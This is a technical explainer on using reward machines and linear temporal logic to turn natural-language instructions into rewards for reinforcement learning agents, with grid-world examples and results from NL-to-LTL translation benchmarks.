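# Using a formal language to turn natural-language instructions into rewards for reinforcement learning agents

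## The problem: from an instruction to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. People state what they want in words, however, so someone has to turn those words into numbers before learning can start. One family of methods translates the instruction into a formal language, a notation with exact rules for grammar and meaning, and uses those rules to compute the reward. Engineers had long used such languages to specify and verify control systems before reinforcement learning researchers adopted them.

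A small example shows what the translation has to achieve. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen et al., 2025) placed an agent in an 8 × 8 grid with six coloured shapes at random positions. One task was, in effect, to go to a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while always avoiding triangles. A person watching could easily tell whether the agent had obeyed. To tell for itself, the agent would have to recognise colours and triangles, remember what it had visited and in which order, and know that reaching even one triangle meant failing the task.

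### Reward, return and value

The grid and its rules make up the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, an array of 8 × 8 × 6 numbers that records the colour and shape in every square and the agent's position. The agent then picks an action, such as a move to a neighbouring square, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory.

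In this grid the observation shows the whole current state, but in many other tasks it shows only part of it. An agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, as Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so the same view of a door could come from many places.

For the instruction above, Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching a triangle. Either event ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. Trajectories of random moves averaged −0.84, so an agent rarely obeys the instruction by luck.

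The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. An accurate value function lets the agent judge which of two squares is better long before any reward arrives.

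Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without rewards. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment and learns from the rewards it receives. Offline reinforcement learning also uses rewards, but learns from a fixed collection of trajectories without further interaction with the environment.

### Why the present moment is not enough

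Suppose two agents stand on the same green circle in identical grids. The first passed through a red circle and a blue circle on the way, while the second walked straight there. Their observations match in all 384 numbers, but only the first agent has carried out the instruction and should receive the reward of 1.

Standard reinforcement learning cannot represent this difference because it assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the last state and the action taken there (*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, 2026). A reward that depends on the history of states is non-Markovian. A value function over the current state alone has the same problem, because a square next to the green circle is more valuable if the agent has already visited red and blue. Such tasks are common outside toy grids. For example, *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) mentions objects that are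 worth collecting only after the agent has met a prerequisite.

The agent could base its decisions on everything it has seen since the episode began, but that record grows with every step and most of it is irrelevant to the task. For the grid instruction, the agent only needs to remember whether it is still looking for red, blue or green. A formal language can supply this compact memory if something detects when the agent has reached a red object.

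### Propositions, labels and the "dax"

A proposition is a basic yes-or-no statement about the current situation, such as "the agent is at a red object". The grid tasks use five propositions (red, green, blue, triangle and circle), each true when the agent is at an object with that colour or shape. A labelling function $L : S \to 2^{AP}$ maps each state in the set $S$ to the set of propositions that are true there, where $AP$ is the set of all propositions and $2^{AP}$ is the set of its subsets. Five propositions have 32 subsets, but many never occur, since no object is both red and green.

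The labelling function discards nearly all of each observation and keeps only what the task mentions. An agent that crosses a red circle, a blue circle and a green circle, with empty squares between them, produces this sequence of labels: {red, circle}, { }, {blue, circle}, { }, {green, circle}. These labels are enough to check whether the agent followed the instruction. Red comes before blue, blue comes before green, and "triangle" never appears.

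All of this assumes that the labels are right, but nothing about the symbol "red" connects it to any of the 384 numbers. Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with a boss who tells you to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". You understand that you should fetch one thing and then discard another, but you can't carry out the order because you don't know what either word refers to.

Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a system of pure symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries. Harnad proposed grounding symbols from the bottom up. Learned or innate feature detectors would pick out categories in sensory input, elementary symbols would name those categories, and longer strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z" would take their meaning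 from the elementary symbols.

Harnad was asking a philosophical question, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes as how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves, regardless of how outside interpreters read them. An engineer who wants to compute rewards only needs the labelling function to mark "red" as true in the states where a person would, and can measure this by comparing the function's labels with a person's.

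Nonsense words make a good test of grounding because an agent cannot have met them before. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) put an agent in a simulated room with three objects. When the agent looked at an object, the environment named it in a sentence such as "This is a dax". The environment then shuffled the objects and told the agent to pick up the dax. Names changed at random between episodes, so the agent had to learn them again each time. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time, and the best two memory designs reached 98% after a billion steps of training. That training relied on a reward of 1 for lifting the correct object, which the simulator could give because it already had a record of which object was the dax. Most settings where one would like to give a machine instructions have nothing that can check the result this way and supply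 a reward.

### Three ways to connect words and reward

One can write the referee by hand, as *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) did for a simulated grid of rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its artificial language, a small part of English, allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions, and a program called the verifier checks whether the agent has carried out the one it was given. The verifier needs only a test for each of the grammar's four kinds of command (go to, pick up, open, put next to) and a rule for each of its three connecting words (and, then, after). The agent earned a reward only when it completed the entire instruction. The reward was $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{max}$, where $n$ is the number of steps it took and $n_{max}$ the number allowed.

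Even when a simulator judged success perfectly, agents of that period learned slowly. An agent needed between 261,000 and 334,000 episodes of reinforcement learning to reach 99% success at walking to a red ball in a single room containing other objects. On the hardest level, behaviour cloning from a million demonstrations reached 77% success. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised that figure to 90.4% with three small changes to the network, which also cut the number of episodes needed for reinforcement learning by up to a factor of three. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had earlier estimated that agents would have to learn at least a thousand times more efficiently before a human teacher could replace the simulator.

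Those figures are now out of date, but the other limitation of a hand-written checker remains. The verifier can check whether the agent has reached the red ball because the simulator records the ball's position. A robot with a camera has only pixels, and Li and colleagues note that it is hard to hand-write a reliable check that works from pixels.

An end-to-end learner does not use the checker. Its developers collect many pairs of instructions and trajectories and train one model to map a whole instruction to actions, or to a reward, with no explicit formal structure in between. The best-known examples are the vision-language-action models that control robots from camera images. Nobody has to define "red", since the model learns its meaning from the pairs. However, Li and colleagues argue that the pairs must cover the broad range of ways people use language in that environment, and that these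 models are prone to fail on instructions that are complex or unlike those in training.

A variant that needs fewer resources uses a vision-language model, a pretrained model that answers questions about images, to score the agent's progress. This approach also has difficulty with tasks where the reward depends on earlier events. Parac and Ardon point out that an image's score should depend on what came before it, and that these models can score an image higher merely because it comes later in the sequence.

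The formal-language approach lies between the two. It keeps the BabyAI verifier's rules for combining simple tests into complicated ones, which generalise well, but replaces the simulator's records with a labelling function that the agent learns from data. A person or a language model first writes the instruction as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that outputs rewards, or as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences in time. The labelling function then turns each observation into a set of true propositions, and the rules of the language turn the sequence of sets into a sequence of rewards. Ground-Compose-Reinforce is named after these steps, which ground the symbols, compose them into a task, and train the agent on the resulting reward. The agent computes this self-generated reward from its own learned labels, so it can differ from the true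 reward that perfect labels would give.

As recently as November 2026, Parac and Ardon wrote that using a reward machine typically requires people to specify the machine and build the labelling function by hand. If people had to do both for every task and environment, the approach would save them little work over writing a checker. Its usefulness therefore depends on producing the task description and the labels with less manual work.

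### The argument in four premises

The case for the formal-language approach comes down to this argument:

1. A person or program can translate the instruction into the formal language without losing what the speaker meant.
2. The agent can ground each symbol from limited data.
3. The language's rules then fix the correct reward for every task written in those symbols.
4. Reinforcement learning can find a policy that maximises that reward.

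Therefore the agent can follow tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

The grid example shows what each premise requires. The translator must decide what the English leaves open, such as whether the agent may cross a green circle on its way to the red one. If the translator decides wrongly, the reward will accurately measure the wrong task. Grounding in the grid means learning five yes-or-no classifiers, no matter how many instructions people later write with them. If a classifier mistakes some triangles for circles, the agent could break the rule without lowering its own score.

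The step from familiar tasks to new ones depends on the third premise. Li and colleagues state that if the learned labelling function agrees with the true one, the rewards will be faithful "by design" for any reward machine over those propositions. They conclude that the training trajectories have to cover the states the agent will meet, but need not contain the sequence of events that a task demands. An agent that has seen red, blue and green circles in separate trajectories can in principle score a visit to all three in order.

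An agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives, even if the reward is correct, so the argument needs its last premise. In the grid, an agent moving at random will sometimes complete a short sequence, but a robot arm moving at random will almost never pick up a box and so may never receive the reward.

If all four premises hold, someone could write a new task for the grid, such as visiting a triangle and a circle in either order, and the agent could learn it without a demonstration or a hand-programmed reward.

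## Reward machines and temporal logic: writing a task formally

A reward machine is a small diagram with a few states, arrows between them, and a condition and a reward on each arrow. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced the idea in 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, worked out its theory. Li and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, AP, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$ with these parts:

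- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and every episode starts in the initial state $u_0$.
- $F \subset U$ contains the terminal states, which end the episode.
- $AP$ is the set of propositions.
- The transition function $\delta_u : U \times 2^{AP} \to U$ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the set of true propositions.
- The reward function $\delta_r : U \times 2^{AP} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward, based on the same two inputs.

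At each step $t \geq 1$ the machine receives the label $\omega_t = L(s_t)$, moves and pays:

$$u_t = \delta_u(u_{t-1}, \omega_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_{t-1}, \omega_t)$$

Because the count starts at 1, the sequence leaves out the label of the agent's starting square. Parac and Ardon include that label, so under their convention an agent that starts on a red circle has already found red.

For the grid, a full table for $\delta_u$ would need 32 entries per machine state, so researchers write edges instead. The edge $\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle$ means that if the machine is in $u$ and the label satisfies the formula $\varphi$, the machine moves to $u'$ and outputs the reward $r$. The formula combines propositions with ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not).

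### The grid instruction, edge by edge

The instruction was to go to a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while always avoiding triangles. The machine has one state for each stage of the task: $u_0$ (looking for red), $u_1$ (looking for blue) and $u_2$ (looking for green). It also has two terminal states, "done" and "failed".

The first edge leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the agent reaches a red object that is not a triangle, so its condition is red ∧ ¬triangle. If the condition were just "red", a red triangle would satisfy both it and the condition for failing, but $\delta_u$ must return a single next state. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, generate machines at random and avoid such clashes in a similar way. Whenever they put a proposition on one edge, they add its negation to every other edge that leaves the same state.

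| From | Condition | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | red ∧ ¬triangle | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | blue ∧ ¬triangle | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | green ∧ ¬triangle | done | 1 |
| $u_0$, $u_1$ or $u_2$ | triangle | failed | −1 |

In all other cases the machine stays where it is and pays 0. Here is a run on an invented sequence of labels:

| Step | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
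|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | {green, circle} | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 3 | {red, circle} | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | {blue, circle} | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| 5 | { } | $u_2$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| 6 | {green, circle} | $u_2$ | done | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 have the same label but receive different rewards because the machine is in a different state at each step. If the agent had encountered a green triangle at step 5, the machine would have moved to "failed" and given a reward of −1, even though green was the colour the agent needed.

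As step 2 shows, this machine lets the agent cross a green circle early without penalty. Forbidding this requires adding edges from $u_0$ and $u_1$ to "failed", which changes the task.

### Why ordinary algorithms then work

Suppose the agent's policy and value function take the pair $(s, u)$ as input, where $s$ is the environment state and $u$ the machine state. The pair behaves like a state in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the agent takes action $a$, the probability of the next pair is

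$$p'(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s'))$. Both depend only on the current pair, the action and what follows, so the reward is Markovian again. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this combined problem the cross-product, and they note that any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore run on it, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy keeps that guarantee.

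A reward machine makes the learning problem larger. The grid machine has three non-terminal states, so the agent has three times as many situations to learn about. A neural network can share much of what it learns across these states. Li and colleagues give their grid policy one extra input per machine state, alongside 2,048 numbers computed from the image. Their comparison methods have no machine and need a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

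The policy depends on $u$, so the agent must keep labelling its observations after training ends. The machine state holds only the memory that the task requires, so an agent that sees only part of its environment may still need some other memory of where it has been.

### The same task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes sequences with formulas instead of diagrams. A formula is true or false of a trace, which here is the sequence of labels from an episode. The logic adds two basic operators, "next" and "until", to ∧, ∨ and ¬. "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these operators.

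| Formula | Meaning | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X red |
| F φ | φ holds at least once, now or later | F green |
| G φ | φ holds at every step from now on | G ¬triangle |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before it | ¬blue U red |

The grid instruction becomes

$$F(\text{red} \wedge F(\text{blue} \wedge F\,\text{green})) \wedge G\,\neg\text{triangle}$$

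The first half means that the agent is at a red object at some step, later at a blue one, and later still at a green one. The six-step run above satisfies the whole formula.

English speakers can easily misread the temporal logic operator U ("until"), because it requires the second event to happen and the English word does not. An agent that never moves obeys the instruction "touch no blue object until you have touched a red one", but it violates ¬blue U red because it never touches a red object. The formula (¬blue U red) ∨ G ¬blue matches the English better, since it also holds if the agent never touches a blue object.

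Such slips are common even among people who know the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran three written surveys and a round of interviews with students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had seen LTL before. Both groups made similar errors. Errors were most common in translations from English into LTL, which is the direction needed to write a task formally.

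### Finite and infinite sequences

Logicians originally interpreted LTL over traces that never end, which suits systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems and traffic lights. On such a trace, no finite run can confirm G ¬triangle, since a triangle may always come later, but a single triangle refutes it. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses the standard terms "bad prefix" for a finite opening stretch whose every continuation violates the formula, and "good prefix" for one whose every continuation satisfies it. F green has good prefixes, but the grid formula has none, because an agent that has visited all three colours could still step on a triangle.

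Episodes end, however, so most work on task instructions uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gave LTLf its modern form. The syntax is the same as LTL's, but "always" means "until the end of the trace". The grid formula is then true of an episode that ends at the green circle without having touched a triangle.

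The same formula can have very different meanings in LTL and LTLf. Over an infinite trace, G F red means that the agent visits red infinitely often. Over a finite trace, it means that the episode ends on a red object, because F red must hold at the last step, where "eventually" can only mean "now". For one task, repeatedly visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, Li and colleagues use the LTL formula G F((red ∧ triangle) ∧ F((green ∧ triangle) ∧ F(blue ∧ triangle))). Under LTLf, this formula would require the agent to be at all three triangles in the final step. When they generated LTL descriptions of recorded grid trajectories, they avoided the problem by treating five occurrences as "infinitely often".

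A reward machine needs no such device. It can omit the terminal state and give a reward of 1 on an edge from the last stage back to $u_0$, so the agent is rewarded for every completed round. For tasks that are defined over infinite behaviour, *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) applies finite-trace formulas to the prefixes of an infinite trace and requires, for example, that every prefix, or at least one, satisfies the formula. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines reward machines with languages over infinite sequences.

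### One common form for many languages

Different tasks are easier to write in different languages. A programmer may prefer regular expressions, the search patterns that text editors use. A variant of LTL that describes past events, with operators such as "yesterday" and "since", suits rewards well because a reward usually depends on what has already happened. Maintaining a separate learning algorithm for each language would be hard, so Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) as a common form into which software can convert all of them.

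The author writes a list of pairs $(r_k : \varphi_k)$, each of which means "pay $r_k$ whenever the history so far satisfies $\varphi_k$". The conversion then takes two steps:

1. Software turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine like the one above that outputs only "accept" or "reject". It accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.
2. The reward machine runs all the automata side by side. Its state is the list of their states, and at each step it pays the sum of the $r_k$ whose automata accept.

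For the grid, the formula above could have a reward of 1 and F triangle a reward of −1. The first formula's automaton has five states (three stages, success and failure) and the second's has two (no triangle yet, or triangle seen). Camacho and colleagues prove that the reward machine needs at most the product of these numbers of states, which is ten here. Only five combinations can occur, because any triangle makes the first formula fail and the second succeed at the same time.

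Unlike the hand-drawn machine, this one gives a second reward of 1 at the next step if the episode continues after the agent reaches green, because the history still satisfies the first formula. Camacho and colleagues had the same problem in a task about delivering coffee to an office. They solved it by adding a clause that allows the agent to be at the office after getting coffee only at the final step.

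The method covers LTLf, backward-looking LTL, regular expressions, and parts of TLA+ and Golog, which are languages for specifying software and agents. It also covers the fragments of ordinary LTL in which a finite prefix can determine whether a formula holds. The main risk is the size of the automaton, which for the temporal logics can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools work well in practice.

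The languages also differ in what they can express. LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions, as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes. For example, no LTLf formula can express "the episode lasted an even number of steps", but a machine with two states can track this by switching between them at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi designed LDLf, a more expressive logic, to close this gap.

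### How a machine differs from other ways to write a reward

A plain reward function depends only on the latest step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it is a reward machine with only one state. They add that programmers usually give the agent this function as a black box, so the agent receives a number but can't see how the task breaks down.

An agent that can inspect the machine learns more from each step. Suppose the agent walks onto a green circle while still looking for red. The step earns nothing, but the agent can tell from the machine's edges that the same step would have earned 1 in $u_2$, and can train on that hypothetical experience too. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to an optimal policy when it uses these experiences, provided it stores its estimates in a table. Camacho and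 colleagues ran a closely related method 30 times in each of three simulated worlds, and it learned far faster than standard Q-learning.

A list of subgoals, such as "red, blue, green", also shows the agent the stages of the task. But a list describes only a single path, so it can't express a choice between routes, a loop, or a rule that applies throughout, like the ban on triangles.

Language models can also write the reward as program code. Parac and Ardon mention systems that generate reward functions over the environment's state, and others that generate a list of subgoals with a small reward program for each. Code is more flexible than a reward machine, since it can count and measure. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prefer formal languages to natural language because they have unambiguous semantics and track progress precisely. Code is also unambiguous, so only progress tracking separates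 a reward machine from a program. A program may not have identifiable stages, whereas every reward machine has a finite list of them. Li and colleagues expect this to let auditors read, simulate and formally verify the reward before anyone deploys the agent. That is plausible for a machine with five states, but they did not test it with auditors.

### What a reward machine cannot express

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can distinguish only a fixed number of situations. It can count to three by using a state for each number, but if episodes can be any length, it cannot check that the agent has visited blue objects exactly as often as red ones, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Formally, reward machines handle exactly the regular languages, those that regular expressions can describe. If episodes last at most 100 steps, no count exceeds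 100 and a machine can make this check, but it may be too large to write or learn from.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, a list from which the machine can remove only the most recent item. In one example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route, as a rescuer might retrace a path known to be safe. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, it removes one move at a time and checks that the agent makes the opposite move.

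The extra memory can make learning much harder. A stack that records up to ten moves in four directions can have about 1.4 million different contents, and a policy that takes the whole stack as input must treat each as a separate situation. In the maze, the top item alone is enough to choose the next move, which cuts the number of situations to five. Another extension adds counters. A machine with two or more counters can in principle carry out any computation, but the number of situations the policy must handle again grows with the values the counters can reach.

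In everyday use, the vocabulary is a tighter limit. The grid's five propositions can't express even simple instructions such as "go to the corner" or "stay close to the red circle". Each new word requires a new proposition and a way to detect when it is true.

Words of degree are even harder to formalize. A proposition is true or false, so "carry the box carefully" has no direct translation. An author could set a threshold and define a proposition such as "the gripper is moving slowly", but then a speed just under the limit counts the same as standing still. In the general definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state can output a reward function of the environment's state and the action. That function could penalize faster movement more, but someone has to write it by hand. *Time to Reason* (2026) gives LTLf a fuzzy semantics, in which formulas can be partly true.

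### One red or both

Another of Li and colleagues' grid tasks is to visit all six objects, with red objects before blue and blue before green. Their detailed description forbids blue until the agent has visited both reds. Their LTL formula for the task contains ¬blue U red, which a single red satisfies. An agent that visits the red circle, the blue circle, the red triangle, the blue triangle and then both greens satisfies the formula but breaks the rule at its second object. The correct condition needs two clauses:

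$$(\neg\text{blue}\ U\ (\text{red} \wedge \text{triangle})) \wedge (\neg\text{blue}\ U\ (\text{red} \wedge \text{circle}))$$

This small change has a large effect on the size of the machine. Under the strict rule, the agent must finish one colour before it starts the next. Each colour needs three machine states (neither object visited, only the triangle, only the circle), and one terminal state brings the total to ten, the same number as in Li and colleagues' machine. Under the looser rule, which is easier to obey, the agent can mix colours, so the machine needs 40 states to record exactly which objects the agent has visited.

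The premise that the language's rules fix the correct reward for every task also follows easily from the definition of a reward machine. If the learned labelling function agrees with the true one in every state the agent visits, both produce the same sequence of labels. The machine starts in $u_0$ either way, and because $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ are functions, the same label in the same machine state always gives the same next machine state and the same reward. By induction, the two sequences of rewards are the same.

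The proof does not show that the machine matches what the person wanted. Greenman and colleagues warn that if users misunderstand the property they have written, "there are no safeguards", and the software applies it anyway. For the instruction to avoid triangles, the formula printed in Li and colleagues' appendix requires the agent to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle but never touch a triangle, which is impossible. The formula belongs to a comparison method, so the error does not affect the reward machines that Li and colleagues used to train their own agents.

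Software can catch a contradiction like that one by searching for any trace that satisfies the formula. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) states that this search is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, so it can be very slow for long formulas, but this formula is short. The confusion between one red and both would pass the same check, because many traces satisfy the looser formula. To find that mistake, someone has to test the formula on an example such as red circle, blue circle, red triangle, and know that this example should not satisfy the formula.

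## Translating natural language into the formal language

To translate an instruction without losing what the speaker meant, a person or program has to choose the propositions, match the phrases in the instruction to them, and get the temporal structure right. For example, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, translate "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as a formula of this form:

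$$F(\text{picked\_red\_box} \wedge F(\text{in\_storage} \wedge \text{put\_down}))$$

The translator had to work out that "it" is the box and that "and" means "and after that". Without the nesting, the formula would be F picked_red_box ∧ F(in_storage ∧ put_down), which a robot could satisfy by putting something else down in storage and then picking up the red box.

### Choosing the propositions

Li and colleagues wrote the list of propositions for their grid by hand. Parac and Ardon instead give a language model all the task descriptions and ask it for one list that every task can share. A short shared list leaves the agent fewer propositions to detect. The language model then splits each task into sub-tasks and writes a small reward machine for each, and their method combines these into one machine.

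Instructions with numbers in them need propositions about measured quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with such quantities and with time limits. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give a formula for being above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour:

$$F_{[0,1800]}(\text{altitude} > 3048.0 \wedge \text{speed} \geq 102.89)$$

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so Ye and colleagues have their model call small programs to convert units to seconds, metres and metres per second. Instructions can also be ambiguous. "The temperature rises above 80 degrees" could describe any moment when it is above 80, or only the moment it crosses 80. Ye and colleagues treat such phrases as crossings only if the sentence explicitly describes a change.

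### From grammars to language models

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of translators. The earliest translators either parsed controlled English, a subset of English with a fixed grammar, or sorted instructions into common patterns such as "visit" and "avoid". From about 2018, researchers trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. Most of the recent translators use large language models.

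A network trained on sentences about red rooms may fail on sentences about loading docks, even if both have the same temporal structure. Lang2LTL and NL2TL, two systems from 2023, addressed this by lifting, or replacing the phrases that describe propositions with placeholders before translating. In NL2TL, the language model GPT-3.5 turns "You have an apple until you eat it" into "prop1 until prop2". A smaller network, T5, translates that into prop1 U prop2, and the program puts the original phrases back. Lang2LTL uses short descriptive words as its placeholders.

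Lifting can introduce errors. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o replaced a sentence's phrases with placeholders but also rewrote the sentence, dropping the word "eventually", which the formula needed. Pronouns are also difficult because they can refer to things that already have placeholders, as "it" and "there" do in "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there".

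Their own system, GraFT, avoids the rewriting problem by using a network that can only attach a number to each word. Zero means that the word belongs to no proposition, and words that refer to the same thing get the same number. T5 then writes the formula one symbol at a time, and GraFT rules out every symbol that would break the grammar. If $z_v$ is the network's score for symbol $v$ and $V_t$ is the set of symbols allowed at step $t$, the probability of choosing $v$ is

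$$p'(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u \in V_t} \exp(z_u)} \quad \text{for } v \in V_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This leaves at most 20 choices per step instead of about 32,000. It guarantees a well-formed formula but not a correct one, since F blue and F red are both grammatical.

GraFT translated at least 99.1% of test sentences correctly on each of three standard datasets after training on 2,000 examples. These datasets are repetitive, though, and the smallest has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, depending on which one they left out. Unfamiliar language explains only part of this drop, because in the same experiment GraFT scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it had trained on.

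### Flagging doubt and asking fixed questions

A translator that is sometimes wrong is more useful if it can detect when it needs help. Sundarsingh and colleagues build the formula one symbol at a time, asking a language model several times what should come next. The share of answers that agree is a rough measure of confidence, but models can be consistently wrong. To correct for this, the method uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It measures how small the right answer's share can be on a calibration set of instructions with known formulas, then sets a cut-off low enough to keep the right answer as often as the user requires.

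If only one candidate survives the cut-off, the program adds it to the formula. If several do, it consults a second language model and keeps the candidates that both models support. If there is still more than one, it asks the user to choose. The result is a guarantee of the form

$$P(\phi \equiv \xi) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $\phi$ is the formula, $\xi$ is the instruction and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user accepts. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% with user intervention as low as 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed any help from the user from 36.5% to 4%.

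The guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in the calibration set, so any particular translation may still be wrong. The user also has to choose between logical symbols, and Greenman and colleagues found in surveys that even people who know LTL often misread them.

Schön and colleagues wanted a translator small enough to run on a robot, so they replaced text generation with multiple-choice questions. Four questions are enough to translate "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2": whether there is a place to visit, which one it is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one it is. A network with about 400 million parameters answers all the questions at once, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas that no list of questions covers, a variant starts with the outermost operator and repeatedly selects a symbol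 to fill each gap.

A multiple-choice translator can be right only if the correct formula is among those it can produce. If $E$ is the event that it is, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E) \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid E) \leq P(E)$$

The questions' answer options could express the reference formulas for 674 (99.4%) of the 678 robot errands from Sundarsingh and colleagues. The translator got 80.0% of the errands right, so nearly all its errors came from wrong answers to the questions rather than missing options.

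Schön and colleagues also tested the translator on 1,992 sentences whose formulas had structures absent from the training data, and on 599 mining-robot commands that used eleven known families of patterns. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Robot errands | New structures | Mining robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
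| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

The multiple-choice translator took 0.055 seconds per errand on a laptop and under a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The two large cloud models were more accurate but still missed about a quarter of the formulas with new structures. Each cloud model ran only once. Each sentence has only one reference formula, so some of the misses may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence.

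### Matching phrases to a particular environment

The table above makes matching look easier than it often is, because every translator received a list of candidate propositions, mostly with names close to the instruction's wording. The GraFT team suspected that such tests hid a weakness, so in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that scores each stage of translation separately.

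The benchmark covers a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. English and colleagues listed the actions and objects available in each. They then used these to fill 43 templates, each pairing a sentence pattern with a formula, and varied the wording. One warehouse sentence is about dropping off "the long chair" at the loading dock and looking for "the glass for alcoholic beverage", for which the correct propositions are deliver(bench, loading_dock) and search(wine_glass). Every sentence comes with one trace that satisfies its formula and one that violates it.

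The search-and-rescue mission deliberately includes an action called "avoid", which is easy to mistranslate. "Avoid the gas leak" would normally become G ¬ followed by a proposition about the leak, but in this mission avoiding is itself a proposition. A translator therefore needs the list of propositions to determine which words belong to the temporal structure.

These are the best scores that English and colleagues report for each stage:

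| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (overlap with the correct ones) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Temporal structure, with correct placeholders supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching a single phrase to a proposition | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Matching every phrase in the sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All stages together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

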